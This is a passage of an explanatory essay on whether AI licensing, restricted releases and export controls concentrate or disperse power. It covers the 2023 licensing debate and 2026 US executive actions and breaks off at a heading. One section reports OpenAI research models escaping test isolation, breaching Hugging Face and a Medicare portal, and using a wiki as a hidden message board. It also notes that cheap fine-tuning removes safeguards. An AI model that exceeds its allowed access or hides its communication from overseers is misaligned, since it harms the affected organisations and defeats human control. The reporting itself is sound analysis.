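# Do AI safety and security measures concentrate power or disperse it?

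## What it means for a safety measure to move control of AI

A safety measure for advanced AI is any rule, restriction or technical control that its backers justify as a way to prevent serious harm, including harm to national security. Examples include licences, tests before release, limits on who may use a model and export controls on chips. Such measures also help determine who controls the technology. A rule that takes a decision away from a company gives it to someone else, usually a government office, and the new decision-maker may be harder to hold to account. A security agency that works from classified criteria, for example, answers to fewer people than a company, which must answer to customers, competitors, courts and the state.

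Most of these measures concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Some developers keep the weights to themselves and let customers send requests to the model over the internet, while others publish the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) uses "open-weight" for a model that third parties can download, run and adapt, which frees them from continuing dependence on the provider. In a restricted release, a developer gives a model only to selected organisations, either before releasing it to the public or instead of doing so. The American company Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let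 the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Anthropic first offered it to a fixed set of critical-infrastructure companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems.

Few companies build models of this kind. In a proposal for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten in the United States and estimated that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the developers with the most computing power in 2025 and 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from cloud companies.

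VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported at the start of December, in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits. A request for limits doesn't settle who would set them or who could lift them.

### The five decisions

Measures are easier to compare if "control of AI" is split into five questions: who may train a model, who holds its weights, who may release it, who gets access to it, and who can overrule any of these decisions. Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people or bodies hold this control and fewer others can check them. It disperses when more bodies, independent of one another, each hold a share.

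Lawyers already make part of this division. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), an analysis of how approval rules might fare under US law, distinguishes approval rules for training a model, releasing its weights and offering access to it through an online interface. A developer barred from publishing a model's weights can still sell access to it, whereas a ban on training prevents the model from existing.

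Suppose a country has three AI developers and a new law that bars anyone from releasing a frontier model without permission from a Model Safety Office. One of the developers, Larkfield, has just finished a model.

| Decision | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Who may train | Any company with the money | Any company with the money |
| Who holds the weights | Larkfield | Larkfield |
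| Who may release | Larkfield | Larkfield, once the office agrees |
| Who gets access | Whoever Larkfield chooses | Larkfield's own staff; outsiders only once the office agrees |
| Who can overrule | Courts, under general law | The office can block a release; courts can reverse the office if the law allows it |

The law doesn't restrict training or possession, so Larkfield's staff can go on using the unreleased model, even to help build the next one. Release now needs two consents instead of one, but whether the second acts as a check depends largely on the last row. If the office must publish its reasons and a court can reverse a refusal, then a company, an agency and a court share the decision. If the president can fire the head of the office at will and there is no appeal, then three developers who used to decide separately all need one official's permission.

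*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* takes the fairly optimistic view that approval procedures contain enough legal safeguards for a developer with a grievance. That seems right for a licence with hearings and appeals, but much less clearly so for an order sent by letter, such as the export directive the US Commerce Secretary sent to Anthropic in June 2026.

### Four routes to concentration

An official who can refuse permission without fixed criteria has more power than the text of a law suggests, because companies have reason to please that official on other matters. The Stimson Center notes that the US government's turn towards model review came soon after a public clash over military use of Anthropic's models, and it warns that governments can use the same tools to discipline a firm. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but it shows why such discretion is a problem even when an official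 acts in good faith, since outsiders can't tell whether that is the case.

Companies also exercise discretion. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel asks who sets the tiers in any system of tiered access, what published criteria they use, and what recourse is open to those excluded. Hurel adds that without a common standard, each company bargains with the government alone. A firm that the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk is in a poor position to refuse a "voluntary" request. More government oversight of AI companies might also make it harder for a company to use AI to seize power but easier for officials to do so, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a research profile from the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

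Compliance costs shift control less visibly, because they take a larger share of a small developer's budget. A $2 million safety report takes 0.1% of the budget of a developer that spends $2 billion a year, but 20% of the budget of a start-up with $10 million. If large firms also help write the rules, they can favour requirements they can afford and rivals can't, which is one way regulatory capture happens.

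Evidence from another field shows that a rule can favour large firms without mentioning size. *Privacy and Market Concentration* tracked which technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, took effect in 2018. Within a week, the websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for EU residents. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, largely to the benefit of companies that Facebook and Google owned. The analogy with AI is only partial, because this concentration came from websites' choices, not from small vendors failing under their own paperwork.

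Lawmakers can keep some of the fixed costs of compliance off smaller firms. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* describes laws that apply only above a certain amount of training computation. When lawmakers first proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, reaching it cost roughly $100 million, so any firm it covered had plenty of capital. But computation gets cheaper, and a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller firms. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, addressed this by adding a second condition, that training cost more than $100 million. The paper also proposes that some rules take effect only once AI tools can do most of the compliance work cheaply. That would help with reports and tests, but not with a compulsory six-month wait before release, which a rich company can survive more easily than a poor one.

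Secrecy is harder to avoid, because there are often good reasons for it. A detailed public account of a dangerous capability may help an attacker. But when the criteria are secret, nobody outside can check whether the gatekeeper applied them evenly or whether the danger was real. Hurel compares the US executive order of June 2026 with the powers of the EU's AI Office. The order provides for the government to preview certain models before anyone else, and a classified threshold determines which ones. The AI Office can demand access to a model under published articles of a statute, so outsiders can read the terms.

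A security agency may also have interests of its own. Leicht suggests in *Cut Off* (2026) that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, might want early access to a new model to learn which software flaws the model could find among those the agency keeps secret, and use them before anyone repairs them. This is conjecture, but if it were true, the secrecy that protects the public from attackers would also conceal this motive.

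The last route is early access for insiders. Letting defenders repair their systems before attackers get the same tool is sensible, and the Stimson Center, which is generally critical of restriction, accepts that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos. But the chosen organisations also get the tool before their competitors do. Hurel argues that a close early-access relationship with the US government can protect a developer from competition and help it win public contracts. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a "governance window" during which large organisations are far ahead of everyone else. During this window, regulators have only a few organisations to watch and trusted organisations can work out safety procedures before powerful models become common, but small groups can also accumulate power and influence.

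How much a head start matters depends on how long it lasts. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 had about the same cyber capabilities as closed models had six to seven months earlier. A single lead of that length might not matter much, but if the same organisations get early access to every new model, they stay about half a year ahead.

### What wide access risks

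Wide access to AI also carries a serious risk. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* anticipates powerful models becoming about as common as computers, which would disperse power to individuals but might also enable them to design biological weapons. The spread of such a capability, known as proliferation, is difficult to reverse with open weights because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies open-weight models as those whose misuse is hardest to prevent and trace.

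Removing a model's safeguards can be very cheap. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which further training on as few as ten hostile examples, at a cost under $0.20, was enough to compromise them. That price was for a closed model that its provider let customers adjust, so keeping weights closed doesn't guarantee that safeguards will hold, but it does let the provider withdraw the service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes graded access instead of open weights because, once weights are open, people can cheaply make altered versions that no evaluator has seen and that nobody can correct afterwards. It concedes that restricting frontier access puts capability in fewer hands. Broad middle tiers and access for vetted researchers would reduce this concentration but not eliminate it.

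A good deal of concentration could have safety benefits. 80,000 Hours notes that a sole developer would have no competitor pushing it to skimp on safety, and that catastrophic misuse would be less likely if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities. It doubts that these arguments are decisive, partly because competition to become the sole developer could make everyone more reckless.

In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, criticises the long-held assumption among safety advocates that fewer leading AI projects would be better. She writes of AI's risks that "if we handle them by massively concentrating power, we haven't succeeded", but she also insists that critics of the advocates' solutions still have to face those risks.

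Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical of restriction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that limits on access gain a few months at most, and that a government determined to maintain them would need licences for each release, restrictions on open weights and eventually control over what researchers publish. They would rather put the effort into resilience, meaning faster software repairs, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar defences that work wherever a threat comes from. Much of the disagreement is about how much a few months' delay helps. It helps a hospital quite a lot if the hospital can patch its systems in that time, but only postpones the attack if there is no staff to do the patching.

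### Compared with what?

A measure should be compared with what would happen if nobody adopted it. One that leaves power with a few people or organizations may still be an improvement, because without it even fewer might hold that power. At the moment, a handful of companies make most of the five decisions themselves. Anthropic, for example, chose the first users of Mythos alone. Giving a regulator a say in such choices would add a second party to the decision.

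Markets can also concentrate even without safety rules. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those that hit the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, so the leading firms may have more potential competitors than they appear to.

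Nobody knows how the AI market will develop. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sketches four futures, which differ in whether models become interchangeable and whether entering the market stays expensive. In one, costs fall sharply and many companies catch up with the frontier. Requiring a licence for every release would then create a chokepoint where none existed. In another, each generation of models needs more money, data and computation than the last, and only the technology giants can keep going. The same licence would then constrain companies that face few other constraints. A judgement about licensing is therefore partly a forecast about the market, and people who disagree about licensing may really disagree about how the market will develop.

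A slowdown raises the same difficulty. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' fear that slowing development at the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. The effect depends on which companies must slow down, because a limit on everyone would preserve the leaders' advantage, while a limit on the leaders alone would give the others time to catch up.

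The comparison also has to include what people do when a rule denies them access to an AI system. Gomes expects many of them to turn to unapproved tools or to providers in other jurisdictions, and cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Such a rule can weaken one company's control without increasing the regulator's.

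### Moving, concentrating, entrenching

People often conflate three questions about AI rules: whether a measure moves power, whether it concentrates power overall, and whether anyone could undo the change. Nearly every measure moves power, since a rule that changed nobody's decisions would have no effect. The Model Safety Office certainly does, but whether it concentrates power depends on all five decisions taken together and on the market it enters. A measure entrenches power when it makes an existing concentration harder to undo.

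The GDPR study shows that concentration can rise without becoming entrenched. The increase among web vendors had faded by the end of 2018, but the law's effect persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Measurements from the first week alone would overstate the lasting change, and market-wide figures from a year later would miss the effect in advertising.

Governments have also given powers back. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once put export controls on encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors that it could use, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and later executive decisions undid the restrictions. The reversal depended on judges who could rule against the government and officials willing to change course.

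80,000 Hours gives reasons why an extreme concentration of power through AI might be different from earlier ones. Strikes lose their force if machines do the work, an AI-run government could preserve a ruler's values after the ruler's death, and a single global power would have no outside rival. These scenarios are speculative and far more extreme than a licensing office, but they suggest checking whether a transfer of control can be reversed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating authority to AI systems need not be permanent while people keep effective decision rights, options for replacement and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The same test works for authority that passes to a regulator.

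Suppose the law behind the Model Safety Office expires after five years unless the legislature renews it, and two or three independent bodies know how to test models. Legislators who regret creating the office can let the law lapse. Suppose instead that the office employs all the qualified testers, keeps its results secret and has spent five years deciding which companies get early access. The legislature could still legally abolish the office, but it would have nobody else to do the testing, and the favoured companies would lobby to keep it.

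## The 2023 proposal to license frontier models, and the argument against it

In July 2023, a group of 24 researchers proposed that governments set safety standards for the most capable AI models and consider requiring developers to hold a licence. The same month Jeremy Howard, a data scientist at the research institute fast.ai, replied that licensing would concentrate power so badly that it might destroy society. Congress never enacted such a licence, though bills before it in 2026 revive parts of the idea. Howard's objection still matters because it applies to any rule that requires a regulator's consent to build or release a model.

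### What the white paper proposed

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) addressed general-purpose models that could threaten public safety. Such a model might help a non-expert make a biological weapon, produce disinformation tailored to each reader, carry out destructive cyberattacks or evade human control through deception. They didn't think any model of the time could do these things to a dangerous degree, but they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might.

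The proposal gave three reasons why ordinary rules about how people use AI wouldn't be enough. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model. Safeguards against misuse are unreliable. Models also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

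Under the proposed standards, developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities, check how well they could control it, and let outside experts examine it. The results would determine whether and how developers released the model. After release, they would run a lighter assessment regularly, perhaps every three months.

The paper described several ways to make developers comply. Governments could begin with voluntary certification, then give a supervisory authority the power to demand information, inspect sites, impose fines and, in serious cases, bar a company from the market. The strictest option was to require a licence for deployment or development. A deployment licence would work rather like drug approval, with the developer showing that it had met the standards before it released the model widely. A development licence would apply before training, which would give the regulator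 a say over who may train a model as well as over its release. It might require protection against theft and an advance assessment of the risks. The paper compared this licence with US rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

The authors would not have licensed the models of 2023. They reserved licences for the riskiest activities, and only where other approaches appeared inadequate.

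Four of the authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind and one Microsoft. Most of the others worked at universities and think tanks, and according to a note, being an author did not imply agreement with every claim. Howard points out the company ties. They are a good reason to read the proposal carefully, since it might have protected those companies as well as restricting them, but they don't show whether its argument is sound.

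The paper also anticipated much of the criticism. It warned that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, that corrupt or authoritarian officials could abuse the power to block models, and that a regulator dependent on industry expertise could end up favouring industry. It suggested remedies including subsidies for smaller developers, action against abuses of market dominance, and a waiting period before former regulators could work for the companies they had regulated. But it did not specify which agency would issue licences or what checks that agency would face, and those details largely determine whether licensing concentrates power or disperses it.

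### Howard's argument

Howard had reviewed a draft with the agreement of two of the authors, and he debated the finished paper that summer in a webinar, GovAI's *How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?*. The argument of Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, can be set out as five premises:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen: nobody can make one that is useful for almost everything but useless for doing harm.
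2. If the law insists on safe models, the public therefore can't have the models themselves. People get a limited service, such as a chatbot, while the company keeps the weights.
3. Full access to a model gives far more power than the service does. Those who have it can retrain the model, study how it works inside and use it to build the next one faster.
4. Licensing fixes who has full access, because a newcomer needs permission to build anything as good as what the leaders already have.
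5. The licensing board has the final say over who may build the most powerful technology in the world, which potentially makes it the most powerful group in the world.

Howard concludes that such an imbalance couldn't last. Everyone who cared about money or power would try to get the full models, through bribery or theft if necessary, and the struggle could end in violence or in the subjection of everyone else.

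This conclusion depends on AI becoming enormously powerful. If progress stalls, Howard thinks licensing would be unnecessary and might give a few companies a protected market, which would be a shame but tolerable. He accepts the white paper's most alarming assumption and argues that it makes a licence more dangerous, so pointing out how powerful future models may be does not rebut him.

### Reducing misuse or ruling it out

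The first premise is hard to dispute. The second follows from it only if regulators insist on ruling out all misuse, which Anderljung and colleagues didn't propose. They would treat a capability as dangerous only if the model significantly increased the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it.

The proposal also included four levels of restriction. A model that almost certainly posed no severe risk would face no extra limits. If tests left serious doubt, the developer might have to keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch for problems for about a year. A model with both safe and dangerous uses could still go on sale, with identity checks on customers and limits on retraining. A model would stay unreleased only if nobody could reliably reduce its severe risks. Banks accept a similar compromise when they check customers' identities, although some money launderers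 still get through.

But a weaker version of Howard's argument still holds. Even if a regulator only wants to make misuse much harder, developers must keep the weights of the riskiest models closed, because users can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are published. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), who both co-wrote the white paper, cite a study that removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models with less than $200 worth of technical resources. The white paper also suggests withholding potentially dangerous capabilities from open release until deployment can be shown to be safe.

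So the second premise holds only for models at the more dangerous levels. The number of such models depends on where the regulator sets the thresholds. According to the white paper's own appendix, there is a risk that regulators will define dangerous capabilities more and more broadly over time.

### How much a licence would add

The gap between insiders and the public, Howard's third premise, is probably wider now than when he wrote in 2023. He observed that no major commercial model had published weights and that companies let customers retrain only older, less capable ones. By 2026 OpenAI also had a powerful research model that it never meant to release, so outsiders couldn't use it even through a restricted service. But no licensing law created that gap, which counts against the premise that licensing determines who has access.

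Much of the concentration in frontier AI already comes from cost. The white paper put the cost of the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, and Howard thought GPT-4 might have cost $100 million. By 2025 the cost could run to billions, and only a handful of American companies were building such systems. Howard also describes advantages unrelated to licences. Google, for example, has more data than anyone else, makes its own AI chips, and learns from the people who use its products.

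He argues that hundreds of companies could afford to train a frontier model, even if it cost more than a billion dollars. If they all wanted to, a board that licensed ten of them would make an enormous difference. In practice few have tried, so a licence would mostly affect companies already close to the frontier and people who hope that somebody will publish the weights of a good model. The second group is much larger. Open release is the only cheap way to get full access, and people who can't afford to train a model can still use published weights unless a licence prevents their release. Howard's fourth premise is therefore stronger as a point about who may release a model than about who may train one.

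Anderljung and Korinek accept that extra burdens on frontier developers may concentrate the market. They want governments to subsidise smaller developers and use antitrust law against abuses of market power. A subsidy can pay for tests and paperwork, but it doesn't help a company whose application the regulator delays or refuses. In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a collection of short stories, safety researchers repeatedly fail to get permission for a harmless experiment while defence contractors with long-standing government contacts easily get theirs. The stories aren't evidence, but such a bias is plausible, because officials may write the forms with familiar applicants in mind and then find those applicants easiest to approve.

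### Could anyone enforce it?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also opposed licensing in 2023, but their argument started from the falling cost of training models. AI Snake Oil's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* points out that training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later.

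Their example from language models was Falcon, then one of the most capable open models. Its developers trained it on 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At Amazon's rates of $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Bulk buyers pay less, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that such a model would cost under $1 million.

Anyone who intends to cause harm can train a model without a licence. To stop them, a government would have to monitor data centres, and as training got cheaper it would have to watch smaller ones and persuade other countries to do the same. Howard adds that people can link personal computers over the internet to train a model together, so full enforcement might require surveillance built into the chips. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that licensing only the most powerful models might be more practical, but they thought it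 would gain a few years at most. By 2026 they estimated that limits on access would gain a few months.

Their figures track the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability. Meanwhile, the newest models have become more expensive, and the few companies that can afford to train them are easy to find. A government could therefore enforce a licence for the newest models, but it could contain each new capability only until many people could afford it.

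A regulator that tries to extend this period will probably concentrate power further. The white paper mentions a threshold of 10^26 training operations, above which rules might apply, and notes that better algorithms will let developers get more capability from the same computation. It suggests lowering the threshold over time to compensate. That would keep dangerous models under the rules, but it would also bring in cheaper models, and the smaller companies that make them, sooner than a fixed threshold would.

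The claim that licensing is unenforceable seems to contradict the claim that it benefits the leading companies. Howard's version is starker because he calls attempts to control the spread of models pointless, yet fears that a licensing board, which would have no power if everybody could ignore it, could become the most powerful group in the world.

The two claims fit together if enforcement is uneven. A company with offices, investors and customers has to obey the law, but a criminal group or a foreign laboratory might not. Licensing could then remove some of the leaders' legitimate competitors while doing little about the people it was meant to stop. The objection is serious, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Howard's. The board would have real power over domestic companies as long as few others could build comparable models.

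Narayanan and Kapoor add that concentration creates safety problems. If thousands of applications run on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them. If many employers screen applicants with the same tool, they may all reject the same person. These problems arise whenever a few models dominate, with or without licensing, so they count against licensing only to the extent that it concentrates the market more than cost already has.

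### A licensing board or a company?

Howard calls the licensing board undemocratic, but nothing in the proposal requires it to be. As with the imaginary Model Safety Office, much depends on whether the board must give reasons for its decisions and whether a court can reverse them. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that regulation aims to move power from private actors to governments that answer to the public, though not all governments and agencies do.

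The system without licences was hardly democratic either. Anderljung and Korinek complained in 2024 that the public had more oversight of how an apartment building was built than of how a frontier model was. They wrote that it wasn't clear what the government could have done if the Commerce Department had learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

A new AI board would lack the detailed published code used by the building inspectors in their comparison. In 2023, tests for dangerous AI capabilities were at an early stage, and the white paper listed objectivity among the qualities that they still needed to develop. A board using such tests would have to rely heavily on its own judgement. Each decision could also affect a large part of the industry, whereas a building inspector's refusal usually affects one project.

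Who has to prove what also matters. For the riskiest systems, Anderljung and Korinek suggest requiring a "safety case", in which the company convinces the regulator that its model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. They have a good reason, since the company knows far more about the model. But a regulator could then block a release by doing nothing. If the regulator had to prove danger instead, the company could release the model unless the regulator acted. Requiring the company to prove safety gives more protection against an unknown danger, and also gives officials more power to delay a company they dislike.

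Even a powerful board wouldn't automatically get everything that Howard's fifth premise suggests, because it could refuse permission but the developer would still hold the weights and run the model. That division is useful as long as the board and the developer are independent. A board captured by the leading companies would protect them from competitors, and a government with too much influence over a licensed company could use the company's models without owning them.

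A board with such safeguards would be more accountable than a company making the same decision privately. Without them, a single national board could be less accountable than several competing companies, because a developer it turns away has no other board to apply to, while a researcher turned away by one company can try another.

### Harm before release

Howard also makes an argument against regulating development that doesn't depend on concentration of power. He says models are mathematical functions that can't cause harm until somebody uses them, so "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". He adds in a footnote that developers should still think about ethics and impact, but that nobody needs to ensure safety at that stage.

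Events in 2026 count against this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, models in the company's internal cybersecurity tests got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data. The model mainly responsible was the research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own involvement five days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

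Another case came to light in September. On 18 June, an OpenAI research model had entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the responsible Australian agency on 10 September, nearly three months later, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

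Howard could reply that testing a model counts as using it. By "use" he means making a model part of a system that can do something, and a cybersecurity test gives a model tools and a task. Developers may also lower a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described incidents at two outside testing partners in which models went beyond the intended limits of such tests.

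That reply doesn't cover what happened before the tests. OpenAI traced the first unapproved internet access to May, when it was still training new research models with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to the results. When the tasks involve using a computer, the model takes actions throughout its training. Howard wrote when developers trained language models mostly to predict text, and it was easier then to regard training as calculation and use as a later step.

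If these actions during training count as use, rules about use must apply inside a developer's laboratory, long before any customer is involved. If they count as development, development can cause harm. Either way, Howard was wrong to say that nobody needs to ensure safety at that stage.

This supports oversight of development, but not necessarily a licence. The known damage was limited, and nobody has shown that requiring an official's approval would have led OpenAI to notice the warning signs. A licence that applied only to wide release wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face model. The white paper had already given companies' internal use of models before release as one reason to consider licensing development as well.

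Hugging Face said its own AI had been integral to detecting and investigating the breach, according to Scientific American. This detail favours Howard's broader case that people outside the leading companies need capable AI to defend themselves.

### Regulating the use, the model or the developer

Howard would rather regulate what people do with AI. Someone who used a general-purpose tool to cause harm would be liable, and the toolmaker usually wouldn't be. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, from November 2023, compares this position to letting anyone buy a hammer while making assault a crime and paying for police to enforce the law.

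Howard would also require anyone planning to connect an AI system to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, and the riskiest connections would need safety checks in advance. Developers might have to publish information about how they built their models, much as food companies print nutrition labels. Governments could separately protect places such as chemical laboratories against misuse. None of these measures would let an official control who may train or publish a model, and Howard hopes that open release would spread access further.

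A duty to disclose planned connections would not cover connections that nobody planned, and nobody at OpenAI decided to connect a model to Hugging Face's systems or the Medicare portal. Fortune (2026) reports that in another case OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, and that independent researchers described the activity. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI then said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour in training, testing or deployment. A rule requiring developers to report serious incidents, which the white paper had suggested, would address this more directly.

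Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object that use-based rules can be more burdensome than rules for developers, because many more people have to follow them. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on people's access to jobs, loans and other important services. They argue that the bill, read literally, could have required an employer to write both documents before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They also point out that a user can't be expected to find a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

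They also criticize rules based on models. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced o1, which performed better when given more computing power to work through a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. The amount of computation used in training had become a poorer guide to what a model could do.

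Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large developers themselves. For example, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules could then apply to everything such a company does, including its security and its internal use of unreleased models.

| What the rule covers | Example | Who has to comply | Would it cover a breakout by an unreleased model? |
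|---|---|---|---|
| Particular uses | HB 1709 in Texas | Developers, distributors and businesses that use AI | Only if training and internal tests count as use |
| Models above a threshold | Anderljung and colleagues' licences | Developers of those models | Yes under a development licence, no under a deployment licence |
| Large developers | Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | Companies above a spending limit | Yes, if the rules include internal activity |

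These categories describe who a rule covers but not how much power the regulator gets. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach could mean either a duty to disclose risks or constant inspections and operating licences like those for nuclear power stations, and they take no position on which. The white paper likewise noted that a government could license either an activity or the company carrying it out.

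Whether regulation requires disclosure or permission probably affects the distribution of power more than whether it applies to models or companies. A large developer that has to report its tests and accidents still decides what to train and release, but legislators, journalists and competitors learn enough to challenge those decisions. Applying the rules only above a high spending threshold also spares start-ups the cost of compliance. But disclosure alone doesn't give anyone the power to stop a dangerous release, so a government that wanted that power would still have to decide who should hold it and who could overrule them.

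Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge a weakness in the spending limit. If models well behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons, a rule that covered only the biggest spenders would miss many of the developers of such models. Strict controls on possessing these models might then seem necessary, but they would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, including with frontier models, which is close to what Howard originally wanted.

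## How the US government took control of access to new models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government used an export-control letter to force two of Anthropic's models offline and a request to get OpenAI to delay the public release of another model. It had no licensing law to rely on, and only days earlier the president had signed an order that disclaimed any power to license AI models. By July, people familiar with the matter were telling CNBC that the White House had begun to choose which organisations got new models first. The White House denied this.

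### April and May: the companies choose

Anthropic alone chose the Project Glasswing partners that got Claude Mythos Preview in April. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of CNBC's report, describes a handful of partners. OpenAI had a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. The two companies often included major enterprise customers when they chose who could use their most powerful models. Their choices left out the public and probably most small organisations. In June the president told federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. A company that starts from its list of big customers could easily miss organisations like these.

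Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The jump is a fair reason for caution, since attackers can do a lot of damage with known but unrepaired flaws. How much the partners gained from their head start is less clear, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it.

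The government's part in this was small, and AI companies still decided what to release and when. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 5 May Commerce announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the AI companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps".

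### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its aims, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), were to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the full text, which sets out a voluntary review:

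1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
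4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are less of a limit than they seem, because the order counts them back from a model's release to trusted partners and doesn't limit how long the model may then stay with those partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) instead describes them as a period before public release. The order also doesn't explain what the government may do if it dislikes what it finds.

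A draft that the president rejected in May would have given the government 90 days for the first stage, while some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted. Commerce had run the testing agreements until then, but under the order an intelligence agency decides which models qualify.

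The president cited only the Constitution and "the laws of the United States" as authority for the order, without naming a statute. Under the order's own terms, its review section does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A closing clause bars anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so a developer whose model the government kept for 60 days would have no claim under the order itself.

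The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also warns that storing sensitive details of several companies' models in federal systems could make those systems a target. Giving one government access to everyone's models would create this security risk even if every official behaved well.

### The letter of 12 June

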